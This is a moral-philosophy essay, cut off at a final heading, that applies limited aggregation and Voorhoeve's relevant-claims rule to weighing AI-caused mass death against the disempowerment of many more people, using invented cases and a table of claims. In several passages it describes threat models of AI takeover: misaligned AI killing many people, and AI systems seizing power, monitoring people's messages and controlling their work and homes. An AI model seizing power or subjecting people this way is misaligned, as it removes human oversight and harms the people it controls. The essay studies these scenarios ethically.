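# Weighing Many People's Disempowerment against Fewer Deaths under Limited Aggregation

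## The choice between deaths and disempowerment, and the rule of relevant claims

Limited aggregation is a position in moral philosophy on when the smaller losses of many people may outweigh a greater loss to one person or a few. Its defenders think that numbers matter in only some of these conflicts. For example, they think enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh one death, but no number of headaches can. Philosophers developed the position with rescues and hospital budgets in mind, but it is also relevant to a choice governments might face because of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), between policies that risk mass death and policies that risk leaving far more people alive but without control over their societies or their own lives.

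A person is disempowered when AI systems, or the people who control them, permanently take over decisions that she used to make or had a share in making. She stays alive and may even be comfortable. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes this loss from extinction and mentions several ways it could happen: AI systems might seize power, a group of people might seize it with their help, or the world might grow too complex for humans to steer. Whether it would happen, and how fast, is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), for instance, criticizes two accounts on which humans lose control gradually. Deaths and disempowerment also need not go together. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* forecasts that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone, which would leave many survivors with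 little or no power.

Suppose a group of governments can stop only one of two threats. The first would kill a million young adults who would otherwise live long and healthy lives. The second would kill nobody, but it would leave a billion other people disempowered until they die of old age. Everyone affected is already alive, and the effects of both threats are certain. Which threat should the governments stop?

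Published work discusses related questions but does not weigh deaths against disempowerment. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, argues that if we are sceptical about adding up small claims, efforts to help people in the very far future, including preventing catastrophes, typically address only extremely weak claims. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* applies a similar way of counting claims to charitable spending. Both concern how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe at all. The verdicts below on the million and the billion are therefore applications of the philosophers' principles, not conclusions the philosophers reached themselves.

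### Claims, and two simple ways to weigh them

Each person in the case has a claim, meaning a moral demand that the decision-maker spare her a loss. We assess each claim on its own, ignoring how many others are in the same position. A claim need not be a right. Bourguignon and Mossé, in *How to Count Sore Throats* (2025), require only that the person have an interest in avoiding the burden. So the governments face a million claims against death and a billion claims against disempowerment, and they need a way to reach a decision from these individual claims.

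Voorhoeve, in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2017), tests the possible rules on two choices facing a public health manager with a fixed budget. In Death versus Paraplegias, the manager can either save one young adult from fatal appendicitis or prevent some number of young adults from becoming paraplegic. In Death versus Headaches, the manager can either save the one life or spare some number of people a mild headache lasting a day. The question in each case is whether any number of people would be large enough that the manager should help them instead.

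Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, uses "pure aggregation" for the view that we should always add up the claims on each side and satisfy the larger total. On this view, the answer is yes both times. Utilitarians accept it, and giving extra weight to people who are badly off does not change the answer. As long as the extra weight is finite, enough headaches still add up to the larger total. In the model case, pure aggregation favours sparing the billion whenever each of them loses more than a thousandth of what a dying person loses.

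Most people deny that many mild headaches could together outweigh a death. Officials in Oregon met a similar objection in 1990, when they ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for the poor, by cost-effectiveness and put capping teeth ahead of treating terminal appendicitis. The public was outraged. In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis and Fairness*, Kamm offers an account of what goes wrong in such rankings. She imagines a crowd of people with mild headaches, none of whom would give up more than the price of an aspirin to save a dying stranger. Even they would not refuse the aspirin money on the ground that their headaches together are worse than a death. No one person suffers all the headaches, and Kamm calls it "a bizarre mistake of reason" to treat many small losses to separate people as if they were one enormous loss.

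The opposite view, anti-aggregation, is that we should satisfy the strongest single claim no matter how many weaker claims compete with it. This prevents any number of headaches from outweighing a death. But it also requires the manager to let ten thousand people, or ten million, become paraplegic to save one life. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) asks whether anyone can honestly believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. An anti-aggregationist would save the million people from death without considering what disempowerment is like, and would do the same if the other threat were lifelong slavery for everyone else on earth.

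### Relevant harms and irrelevant sore throats

Limited aggregation tries to hold, without contradiction, that enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can. The usual approach comes from a remark in T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Scanlon wrote that when a lesser harm is "serious enough to be morally 'relevant'" to a greater one, we should take into account how many people would suffer each. When it is not, we should prevent the greater harm regardless of the numbers. In Scanlon's best-known example, a man called Jones is receiving agonising electric shocks in a broadcasting station during the World Cup final. Stopping the shocks means cutting off the match, and it seems that we should stop them no matter how many people are watching.

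A claim is relevant if it is serious enough, compared with the stronger claim it faces, to count at all. Mann (2026) describes the resulting position, the Relevance View, as an influential account of our duties to assist others. Scanlon more modestly said in a later comment that he had been "under no illusion" that he "had solved the problem of aggregation" (quoted in Zhang 2024, *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*).

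Frances Kamm reached a similar idea from a different kind of case. Two people are mortally ill, and there is only enough serum to save one of them. They need very slightly different amounts. In the version in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Rationing, Irrelevant Utilities, and Inter vs Intrapersonal Distribution* (2012), saving the first would leave just enough serum to cure a third person's sore throat. If every benefit counts, the first patient should get the serum because of the sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not decide who is saved. Under her Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, some gains and losses are too small to count in a decision when other people have much more at stake, so we should toss a coin.

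Bourguignon and Mossé explain the coin toss by saying that fairness entitles the second patient to an even chance of living, and that someone else's sore throat is far too slight to take that chance away. Their explanation allows that a claim of middling strength might be enough. Kamm holds, for example, that no number of people facing paralysis in one leg could outweigh a single death, but that one such person's claim could settle which of two people to save. So a claim can matter in a decision about lives without being able to outweigh a life. If some forms of disempowerment are like the paralysed leg, a billion cases would not justify letting the million die, but they might decide between two policies that would each save a million.

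The most persistent objection to limited aggregation is an argument from Norcross. Enough mutilations are worse than one death. Enough cases of some slightly lesser injury are worse than those mutilations, and so on down through broken ankles and mild sprains to headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, some number of headaches is worse than one death. To reject this conclusion, we must either find a step where no number of the lesser injuries is worse than the greater ones or deny that "worse than" is transitive.

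Kelleher (2014), in *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation*, separates the question of which outcome is worse from the question of what we ought to do, a reply that most defenders of relevance can share. Even if Norcross is right about outcomes, it may be that we ought to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Kelleher illustrates this with three Scrabble players. Anne always beats Bill, Bill always beats Clara, and Clara always beats Anne. The wise bet depends on who is still in the tournament, and there is nothing irrational in that. The analogy shows that such cycles are possible, but not that headaches are in fact irrelevant to death. Kelleher is unsure whether anything beyond very firm intuitions supports the idea of relevance.

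### Aggregate Relevant Claims

The most exact statement of limited aggregation is a rule that Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, named Aggregate Relevant Claims, or ARC. It has five clauses:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete when the decision-maker cannot satisfy them all.
3. A person's claim is stronger the more she would gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it.
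4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim competing with it.
5. The decision-maker should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, each weighted by its strength.

Neither half of the third clause has absolute priority. A large gain to someone moderately well off can give them a stronger claim than a small gain gives someone who is badly off, so ARC does not always require helping the worst-off person. The 2017 version of the clause mentions only health-related well-being, but a disempowered person may be in perfect health, so this report uses the 2014 version, which covers well-being in general.

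To apply ARC to the model case, we need to know whether a claim against disempowerment counts when the competing claim is against death and, if it does, how much it adds to the sum. Let a death claim have weight 1 and a disempowerment claim weight *w*. If disempowerment is relevant, the governments should spare the billion as long as 1,000,000,000 × *w* is greater than 1,000,000, that is, as long as *w* is above 0.001. Almost any loss worth worrying about would weigh more than that. If disempowerment is not relevant, the billion claims add nothing and the governments should save the million, so with numbers this unequal the choice depends almost entirely on the fourth clause.

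Voorhoeve defends the fourth clause by arguing that there are two ways of treating people as equals and that both appeal to us. The first gives everyone's well-being equal value, so satisfying a thousand claims of a given strength is a thousand times as important as satisfying one. The second, which owes much to Thomas Nagel, holds that each person has a separate life to lead and that we should compare what is at stake for her with what is at stake for each other person, one at a time. The stronger claim always wins such a comparison. ARC compromises between the two by adding up claims without departing too far from the results of the one-to-one comparisons. Voorhoeve sets the limit by asking whether the person with the weaker claim could permissibly put it ahead of a stranger's stronger one. Someone could do so to avoid paraplegia but not to avoid a headache.

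John Halstead has objected that anyone can combine two conflicting approaches, and that this combination looks designed to produce the answers people already wanted. Voorhoeve replies that fitting our firmest judgements is part of what supports any moral principle, and that the line between relevant and irrelevant claims comes from within the one-to-one approach. This reply seems fair, but Voorhoeve says explicitly that the argument assumes the merits of one-to-one comparison. If a reader isn't drawn to comparing people one at a time, ARC gives her no reason to change her mind, and she can simply add up everyone's claims.

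### Where AI policy departs from the simple case

Voorhoeve defends ARC under four simplifying assumptions. The decision-maker knows for certain what each option will bring. The harms occur naturally, and the decision is about public action to relieve them. Each option gives each person either the best or the worst outcome possible for her. The claims in favour of any one option are either all relevant or all irrelevant.

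The model case deliberately stays close to these assumptions, but real AI policy breaks all of them. Nobody knows whether a given policy would lead to deaths, disempowerment, both or neither, so people face a risk, and usually no one can say in advance who the victims will be. The harms would come from systems that companies built and governments allowed, rather than from natural causes, and some of the people choosing the policy might share the blame. Intermediate outcomes are also likely. A third policy might slow the technology down and leave people with some of their power, which for many of them would be neither the best nor the worst available outcome.

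The fourth assumption may be the hardest to do without. A policy that lets a million people die will also leave others injured or bereaved, and a policy that disempowers a billion will take much more from some than from others. Tomlin points out that even patients with the same condition experience it differently, so groups whose members all have equally strong claims hardly exist outside philosophers' examples. When groups are mixed, the fourth clause becomes ambiguous, because it is no longer obvious which claim to measure the others against. Judging an actual policy therefore requires an account of mixed groups and of risk, in addition to a verdict on the million and the billion.

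Even the first step depends on whether disempowerment is relevant to death, and there are three possible answers. One is that it never is, because life under someone else's control is still life, so the governments should save the million even if everyone else alive would be disempowered. Another is that it always is, so the governments need only add up the claims on each side. The third is that it depends on the form disempowerment takes, since the word covers anything from losing a say in government to having no control over where one lives, what work one does and whom one sees. Norcross's steps could be built from these forms of disempowerment as easily as from injuries. The "never" answer is hardest to believe when disempowerment is severe enough to begin to resemble lifelong imprisonment. The "always" answer is hardest to believe when it is mild, since a person's private life might then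 go on much as before.

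## Stating what each disempowered person loses

Most writing about AI and disempowerment describes a loss to humanity, but ARC compares the claims of individual people. We therefore need to know what each disempowered person loses before we can ask whether that loss is relevant to death.

### From humanity's loss to one person's

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines an argument whose last premise is that the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilization could realistically reach.

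The premise concerns how good the long-run future will be, and most of that value would go to people who do not exist yet. A woman alive today cannot count it among her own losses. If civilization lost a future spread across the galaxy while she lived comfortably to ninety, the premise would be true but her claim would be weak. Conversely, Carlsmith grants that AI systems might create a good future on their own, in which case disempowering humans would reduce the future's value much less. Someone those systems had confined to a compound in the meantime would still have a strong claim.

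Carlsmith also denies that humans have "some deep right to power" over the AI systems they build. He thinks sharing power with AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, might turn out to be right, provided that humans choose it knowingly. If he is right, a person's claim against disempowerment has to rest on what losing control does to her, and perhaps on whether she had any say in losing it, rather than on an entitlement to rule machines.

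Bales comes closer to stating what each person loses by separating three kinds of disempowerment. Domination means that someone has illegitimate power to make people do what they otherwise would not. A basketball coach who runs a team with its consent and for its benefit has power over the players without disempowering them. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build a good day-to-day life, for example by finding food and shelter or forming friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses the influence it would otherwise have had over how civilization develops.

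Bales defines disenfranchisement as something that happens to the species, whereas domination and incapacitation happen to individuals. If a dictator took over the world with the help of AI, humanity would not be disenfranchised, because a human would still be in control, but everyone else would have lost all their say. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales 2025) argues that we should take extreme concentration of power seriously alongside takeover by AI systems. For our purposes, we should ask what happens to each person's share of influence, whoever ends up with it.

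Humanity could also be disenfranchised as a species while some people have little to complain about. Bales imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilization across the rest of the Milky Way. Humans would then have no say in most of what happened, but a bus driver in Leeds probably wouldn't much miss having that say.

### Three lives

People could be disempowered without AI systems seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because firms and states need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60% of GDP. If AI systems did most of the work, governments could tax AI profits instead of wages, and automated police would not refuse orders.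 Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to their citizens.

How bad disempowerment would be for one person depends on how far it goes. Political disempowerment, dependence and personal subjection are three degrees of it, from least to most severe. They are based on Bales's distinctions, which Bales does not apply to individual lives. The people who illustrate them are invented. Each is twenty when disempowerment begins and would live to eighty with or without it.

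Marta lives under political disempowerment. She still votes, but whoever wins enacts laws that AI systems have drafted, because no politician understands the law well enough to change it. She lives on income from shares in AI companies that she owns outright. She has moved to the coast, teaches the cello to a neighbour's children and is thinking of leaving her boyfriend. Nobody interferes with any of this. Kulveit and colleagues call such an outcome relative disempowerment, because people keep their wealth and comfort while their influence shrinks.

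Daniel's flat is as good as Marta's, but he owns nothing that earns money and depends on a monthly payment from a state that taxes AI firms. The system that runs the payments can stop them without giving a reason. It has never done so to anyone he knows, but he no longer jokes about the government online. Kulveit and colleagues warn that sharing out the wealth from AI has the side effect of giving the state economic leverage over the people it supports.

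Whether Daniel has lost much more than Marta depends on an old dispute about whether power over you makes you less free even when it isn't used. Philip Pettit and others hold that anyone who could interfere with you at will dominates you, even if they never do. Bales takes no position on this and concentrates on power that AI systems actually exercise. If being subject to unexercised power is no loss in itself, Daniel has lost only a few jokes and his peace of mind.

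Many people who start out like Marta would also probably end up like Daniel. Marta's shares are safe only while the courts protect them, and she can no longer influence the courts. Bales mentions that AI systems might build institutions that limit what any one of them can do to humans, but something like that would have to last sixty years for Marta's life to stay as it is.

Ines lives in personal subjection. An AI system assigns her work and tells her which district to live in. It reads her messages, has twice cut off her contact with friends, and refused her application to live with her partner. She eats well and has a good doctor. Bales suggests that AI systems might seek this kind of power to use people's labour or to stop them from interfering. A system could achieve either aim without treating anyone as badly as Ines, by paying wages or by keeping people away from a few dangerous technologies.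 Her situation becomes more likely if AI systems have long-term, large-scale goals, because even minor human interference might then seem worth suppressing.

Kulveit and colleagues describe still worse outcomes, in which AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. Hunger and early death give people familiar claims, which we should count separately. In the examples, Marta, Daniel and Ines stay fed and healthy, so their claims depend only on the loss of control.

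### Age and duration

Ines loses sixty years of self-direction. Her grandmother, who is eighty and has perhaps eight years left, loses far less under the same system.

Voorhoeve (2018), in *Healthy Nails versus Long Lives*, concludes that we should measure the burden of an illness over the person's whole life. He uses disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is one year of healthy life lost. If a twenty-year-old has an illness with a burden of 0.09 DALYs a year until he dies at eighty, he loses 0.09 × 60 = 5.4 years' worth of health. Paraplegia, at 0.3 a year, amounts to 18 DALYs over the same sixty years. The first illness sounds minor if we look only at its annual burden, and a Dutch advisory council had proposed that public funds should not pay for treating anything below 0.1.

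Suppose that each year of subjection is as bad for Ines as a year of paraplegia. She then loses the equivalent of 18 good years, while her grandmother loses 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The grandmother's claim is also weaker because ARC gives more strength to the claims of people who would end up worse off. Without help, the grandmother will have had the equivalent of 85.6 good years, Ines 62, and somebody who dies at twenty only 20.

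Multiplying by years treats every year alike, but self-direction may matter more in some years than in others. Many people choose their work, their partner and where they live as young adults, so ten years of subjection from the age of twenty might be a greater loss than fifteen years from the age of sixty. The loss might also end before the person dies. Bales suggests that AI systems might control humans only while human labour was useful or human resistance was dangerous, and then leave them alone. The billion people in the model case are disempowered for life, and their claims would be weaker if a policy disempowered them for only ten years.

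### Well-being and the value of choice

The figure of 0.3 for Ines was only a supposition. ARC measures claims by well-being, and a comfortable disempowered person may lose very little of it. If the unit is a healthy year, as in Voorhoeve's medical examples, Marta, Daniel and Ines lose nothing. Counting happiness might not change the result much. Kulveit and colleagues accept that quality of life need not fall below its current level, and they expect that entertainment and drugs for pleasant moods could become abundant. Marta might be happier than she would have been in a job she hated. If she gained overall, she would have no claim against disempowerment under ARC.

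We could answer that directing one's own life is part of well-being, however one feels about it. But then the size of each person's loss depends on how large a part it is, and ARC does not settle that.

Scanlon (2013) offers a more direct measure in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, which describes three kinds of reason for wanting what happens to us to depend on what we choose. Some are instrumental. For example, I am more likely to enjoy my dinner if I order it myself. Others are representative (Scanlon's name for them varies). I want to pick my wife's anniversary present myself because it will then express my feelings, even if she would have picked a better one. The last are symbolic. When people normally decide something for themselves, a person who isn't allowed to is marked as less than competent, which is why teenagers may feel humiliated if their mothers insist on choosing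 their clothes.

AI affects these reasons differently. The instrumental value of choosing for oneself depends on how well the alternatives work, so someone who cannot read the menu may do better if a friend orders. If an AI system is better than Ines at finding work that suits her, she has little instrumental reason to choose for herself, and the instrumental reason is probably the one most people would give first. Her representative reasons remain, because even an excellent job reflects nothing about her if she had no part in choosing it. In *The Significance of Choice* (2024, first published in 1988), Scanlon gives the similar example of wanting to write the lectures personally, though a talented graduate student might do it better.

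Ines's symbolic reasons depend partly on how other people live. If AI systems made such decisions for everyone, no human would rank below any other, and some of the humiliation would disappear. The humiliation would be worse if a small ruling group still made its own choices. So the strength of Ines's claim can depend on who controls her and whom else they control, even though we assess the claim for her alone.

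People also differ in how much they care about choosing, and there are some choices nobody would want. In Scanlon's example, a guard forces Sophie to choose which of her children will live, and she would have been better off if he had chosen. Since a policy-maker cannot learn what every choice is worth to every person, Scanlon thinks moral argument has to use rough standard values. We think it very important that people can choose what they wear and whom they live with, and much less important that they can choose how other people dress, eat and live. By this standard, Ines loses the most. Marta loses the least, because she has mainly lost a share in deciding how everybody lives, though having an empty vote may still be an insult to her.

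The two measures can rank the same lives in opposite orders. Suppose the system that manages Ines knows her well and gives her work she enjoys and company that suits her, and she seldom thinks about the alternatives. Daniel lies awake before each payment. Daniel loses more well-being than Ines, but Ines loses far more in the value of choice, because Daniel still decides where he lives and whom he loves. Scanlon expects such conflicts and writes that the demand for choice and the demand for welfare are "quite independent".

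How Ines came to be content also matters. On Scanlon's account, an ordinary upbringing does not undermine the value of our choices, but brain stimulation does, because the choices it produces no longer reflect what we actually prefer and value. Very persuasive AI would fall somewhere between the two. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems could learn to override people's judgement reliably. If that happened to Marta, her private life would no longer be free, and we would have misclassified her.

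Adding the two measures together would count the instrumental reasons for choosing twice, because they are reasons to expect a better life and well-being already covers that. Only the representative and symbolic reasons add anything new. ARC as Voorhoeve states it does not include them, so counting them extends the rule. The extension seems reasonable, because Scanlon treats the value of choice as a ground for objecting to a policy, and Kugelberg (2021), in *Values for victims and vectors of disease*, uses it that way in discussing lockdowns. But a strict follower of ARC could reject the extension, and would then have to treat the contented Ines as having lost very little.

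### What she would have controlled anyway

Marta has lost her say in government, but she may not have had much of one, since she had one vote among millions. Most people never shape a law, and many live under governments that no election can remove. Even in private life, an employer may decide how somebody who badly needs her wages spends most of the day.

We should compare a person's life under disempowerment with the life she would have had if the governments had chosen the other policy. Bales's definition of disenfranchisement suggests this comparison, because it refers to the influence humanity would otherwise have had. ARC requires it too, because the strength of a person's claim depends on how much she would gain from help.

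As a result, claims vary from country to country. People who already live under a cruel dictator might lose little if AI systems replaced him. The dictator would lose enormous power, but by Scanlon's standard values, control over other people's lives counts for much less than control over one's own. Ines's claim is stronger if the other policy would lead to a future in which AI made people richer and freed them from bad jobs, because she loses the choices she would have had in that future, which are more than most people have today.

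Marta may have lost something substantial even though her vote rarely changed anything. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the votes, taxes and labour of all citizens together gave the government a reason to treat her decently. She personally benefited from that protection, so her claim includes her own loss of it, and her neighbours' claims include theirs. The protection's value to her depends on how likely someone is to mistreat her later. She has lost very little if there is no chance of that, but if there is a real chance, part of her loss is the risk of ending up like Ines.

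### When each step is trivial

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people can be disempowered without anyone deciding to disempower them. A person's bank lets an AI system decide on loans. Her town stops holding public meetings because hardly anyone comes. Her employer automates half her department, and a few years later the other half. Most of these changes do little more than annoy her. If we compared each one separately with a death, we would dismiss it as we dismiss a headache, and we could keep doing so until she had lost nearly everything.

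Tomlin, citing Larry Temkin and Scanlon, notices the same problem in health care. One minor ailment may not be relevant when weighed against a death, but a lifetime of untreated ones may be, so it seems better to judge the policy or the whole sequence of decisions. Limited aggregation allows this kind of adding up. Kamm objected to adding headaches that different people suffer, but here a single person suffers all the losses, and we have to add them up to describe her life correctly.

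Adding up a person's separate losses might understate the total harm. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of influence reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need workers can also use their wealth to shape the law. Early losses also do less harm while the person can still change banks or move to another town.

How much of each person's loss a decision-maker should count depends on what it controls. A government that can allow or prevent the whole transition should count everything each person would lose in it. A ministry deciding only whether to automate its tax office should count the difference that decision makes, including how much more likely it makes the later steps. But a hundred ministries could each find, correctly, that their own decision hardly matters, so no one will weigh each person's full claim unless somebody is responsible for the whole sequence.

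Someone might object that the person agreed to most of these changes by installing the assistant and accepting the terms. In the 2013 essay, Scanlon discusses a man who clicks "Agree" on a software update without reading it and then wonders whether he has signed away half his income to Bill Gates. Scanlon thinks the click matters less than whether others gave the man a good enough opportunity to choose, including a reasonable chance to understand what he was accepting.

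Gradual disempowerment would give people a poor opportunity of this kind. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people who avoid AI would lose social connection, and hardly anyone who installs an assistant could know that she was helping to end her say in government. Her agreement therefore does little to weaken her claim. A well-informed referendum would weaken people's claims more, especially those of people who voted in favour, and would be closer to the deliberate choice Carlsmith has in mind.

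### A worksheet of claims

The table lists the claims of people who would otherwise have lived free and healthy lives in a democracy. The yearly losses are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them. Even the 0.3 for subjection rests on a guess that subjection is as bad as paraplegia. Ines appears twice, and the two rows differ only in how she feels about her life. That difference alone makes her loss, measured by well-being, fifteen times as large in one row as in the other.

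| Claim | Years | Assumed loss per year | Total loss, in good years | Good years in the whole life | Choices lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death at 20 | 60 | 1 | 60 | 20 | All |
| Marta: political disempowerment from 20 | 60 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 79.4 | A share in public decisions |
| Daniel: dependence from 20 | 60 | 0.05 | 3 | 77 | A share in public decisions, and anything that might put his payments at risk |
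| Ines: subjection from 20, unhappy | 60 | 0.3 | 18 | 62 | Work, movement, friends, home and partner, as well as public decisions |
| Ines: subjection from 20, contented | 60 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 78.8 | The same as when she is unhappy |
| Ines's grandmother: subjection from 80 | 8 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 85.6 | The same kinds of choice, after a life she had largely directed herself |

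## Testing relevance by what a person may refuse to give up

If Ines is unhappy, she loses the equivalent of 18 good years over her lifetime, while Marta loses less than one. ARC counts such losses against a death only if they are strong enough compared with it, but the rule doesn't set that threshold. To set it, Voorhoeve starts from a judgement most of us already make about our own lives, namely how much we may keep for ourselves when giving it up would save a stranger.

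### How the test works

We first take the position of one person with the weaker claim. We imagine that she cares about herself as much as morality permits, and about strangers only as much as it requires. Voorhoeve calls this the permissible personal perspective. We then compare her claim with one stranger's claim to life, leaving everyone else out, and ask whether she may treat her own as at least as important. If she may, her claim is relevant.

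The 2017 version puts the same idea in terms of sympathy. We can sympathize with a person's wish to press her claim if we would also want to press it in her position, with that same outlook. Following Adam Smith, Voorhoeve means a moralized sympathy, in which we imagine her with the desires she ought to have and need not share her actual desires. A survey of what people would sacrifice therefore couldn't settle which claims are relevant. Headaches remain irrelevant even if a hypochondriac would let a man die to avoid one, and paraplegia is still relevant even if a saint would give up her legs for a stranger.

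Voorhoeve imagines a man about to become paraplegic and a stranger with a terminal illness. Nobody caused either condition, the man can afford to treat only one of them, and no one else can help. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but the man does nothing wrong if he treats himself. It would be wrong, however, for him to let the stranger die to avoid a headache.

Losses smaller than paraplegia can also pass the test. Voorhoeve, in *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do*, says that a person may save her own arm rather than a stranger's life. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, allows that a man might save his arm, but thinks he ought to let his umbrella go. Van Gils, in a thesis on whether Scanlon's moral theory can use this test, notes that Scanlon requires us to rescue people at a "slight or even moderate" sacrifice but would not require us to give up an arm.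 So a claim is relevant, roughly, when giving it up would be more than a moderate sacrifice. For the many losses between an umbrella and an arm, we have only our judgement about what one person owes another.

### May Ines refuse subjection?

Suppose a system is about to take over the life of Ines, who is twenty. She has enough money either to move to a country the system cannot reach or to pay for an operation that a dying stranger needs, but not both. Nobody else can pay for either. May she move?

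It seems clear that Ines may refuse. If someone may keep her arm rather than save a stranger, she may also keep anything whose loss would be at least as bad for her. Many people would probably rather lose an arm than have someone else decide, for sixty years, where they live, what work they do and whom they see. In a passage that Van Gils quotes, Thomas Nagel says a person can reasonably reject a principle that would require her to "abandon most of my life to save yours". Nagel was discussing what affluent people owe to the destitute, where the loss comes from an endless series of rescues, but Ines would lose a similar amount by making just one.

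This is the most secure of the verdicts, but it depends on her having sixty years of self-direction to lose. If her eighty-year-old grandmother refused, she would be keeping eight years of self-direction while a young stranger died, and it is much less clear that she may do that.

However, perhaps Ines may refuse because nobody has to be used for another's ends, regardless of how much she would lose. Someone could refuse to be the slave of a kind master even if she would be better off with him. If Ines may refuse because she has a right against being used, we can't infer the size of her loss from that permission, and ARC compares the sizes of losses. Voorhoeve's medical cases avoid this problem because the threats are natural and no agent is taking anything from anyone.

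Ines's loss could also have a natural cause. Suppose an immune disorder would leave her comfortable and wouldn't shorten her life, but she could survive in only one district, do only one kind of work and meet only a handful of people, not including her friends or her partner. She has a single dose of a drug that would prevent the disorder, and a stranger needs the same dose to live. Nobody would be using her or giving her orders, but she would lose nearly all the choices that the system would have taken from her.

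It still seems that she may take the dose, since the disorder would restrict her life at least as much as paraplegia would. So her loss is large enough to be relevant even if she has no right against being used. The variant probably understates her original claim, because it leaves out the surveillance and the humiliation. If she does have a right not to be used, that is a further objection to using her, and we need not add it to the size of her loss.

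The case is harder to judge if the doctors can tell in advance that the one job and the few companions will happen to suit Ines. She would then lose little well-being, and Voorhoeve's test lets a person give extra weight only to her own well-being, so applied strictly it implies that she owes the stranger the dose. That seems too demanding. A woman who loves her partner may refuse to give him up even if she knows she would be happy with the replacement. This is a reason to include the value of choice in the test as well as in the measure of Ines's loss, though doing so extends what Voorhoeve proposed.

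Losing her life projects to subjection helps explain why Ines's loss is so large, but the loss of a project should not automatically make a claim relevant. Dale Dorsey has proposed that harms which thwart such projects are worse than any number of harms which don't, and this might seem to explain the verdicts above. Schönherr (2017), in *Still Lives for Headaches*, replies with the case of Bob, who wants to be a trombonist but has to settle for the flute, his second choice. It is hard to believe that sparing Bob this disappointment matters more than sparing a million people a month of severe migraines. If losing a project automatically made a claim relevant, political disempowerment would be relevant for a lifelong campaigner and irrelevant for her neighbour, even if the campaigner could find something else she liked nearly as well.

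### Daniel's payments

Daniel could use his savings to buy a small business and stop depending on the state, or he could pay for the stranger's operation. One reason to think he may buy the business is that few of us think people act wrongly when they pay into their pensions every month, though the money could save lives elsewhere. But we allow this partly because there would otherwise be no end to what they had to give. When there is only one stranger to save and there will be no others, it is harder to accept that Daniel may let him die to avoid worrying about his payments from the state.

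A comparable illness would be one that a daily pill controls completely, as long as the supply continues. Whether someone may protect herself from this illness rather than save a stranger's life depends on how likely the supply is to fail and what would happen to her if it did. If failure were very unlikely, we would probably expect her to save the stranger. The comparison leaves out that somebody can withhold Daniel's payments at will, which for Pettit would be the main part of his loss. Dependence is therefore a borderline case, and how we decide it depends on that older dispute about freedom as much as on the test.

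Van Gils thinks people can reasonably disagree about whether one harm is relevant to another, and that the disagreement matters more when an institution decides for everyone than when a person decides for herself. An institution's answer sets or reinforces a rule, and people need to know what the rule is. So if governments had to choose between a million deaths and a billion cases of dependence, they would need a public procedure for settling whether dependence is relevant to death, rather than leaving it to whichever official was on duty. The test doesn't supply such a procedure.

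### Losing what nobody holds alone

Suppose Marta can save a drowning man only by crossing a bridge that the law has closed. She knows that the only penalty for crossing is losing the vote for life. If she let him drown to keep her vote, hardly anyone would excuse her. At first, giving up the vote seems to be a moderate sacrifice, and one that she owes him.

But the bridge case differs from political disempowerment because she would be the only person excluded. That makes her loss worse in one way, because exclusion would mark her as less than her fellow citizens, and Scanlon's symbolic reasons for wanting a choice would fully apply. It also makes her loss milder, because her neighbours would still vote and the government would still have to answer to them. In the model case, nobody is singled out, but nobody is left to hold the government to account.

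We could instead count only Marta's share of control over humanity's future. That share is so small that she plainly may not let someone die to keep it, so no number of people in her position would have a relevant claim. This result is strange, because the shares together make up all the control that humans have, and humans could lose all of it without anyone having a claim that counts against a death. We can say how bad one person's headache is without mentioning anyone else's, but what Marta's vote is worth to her depends on whether other people still have theirs. Her loss must therefore be more than her fraction of the total.

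The better reading compares Marta's whole life under rulers who answer to no one with her life in a society that still governs itself. This comparison, which we also used to state her claim, includes any danger she faces because her neighbours have lost their votes too. To run the test, we can give Marta the choice Ines had. She can either move to a self-governing country, where her private life would be much the same, or pay for the operation.

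We should not give her the power to stop the takeover for everyone. She might then be permitted to stop it and let the stranger die, but largely because stopping it would benefit billions of other people. The test is meant to compare one person's claim with one other person's, and we would be adding up the claims of billions before knowing whether we may.

If Marta's private life would stay free and comfortable, she should pay for the operation. Her reason for leaving would be that she wanted to live under laws that she and her neighbours could repeal, and this seems too weak to justify letting a man die. People often endure prison or risk death for political freedom, and Van Gils observes that people sacrifice their health for autonomy. But they are risking their own lives and health, whereas Marta would be leaving someone else to die. Many of them are also fighting for other people's freedom,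 or for protection from torture and arbitrary arrest, which Marta already has.

So her claim against a death is probably irrelevant, although this verdict is less secure than the one about Ines. Someone who has lived under a comfortable dictatorship might think that having no say is a greater loss than it looks from outside. The verdict also depends on her private life staying free for sixty years. If there is a serious chance that she will end up like Ines, moving abroad would also protect her from subjection, and it is much easier to accept that she may go.

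### From a personal permission to a public choice

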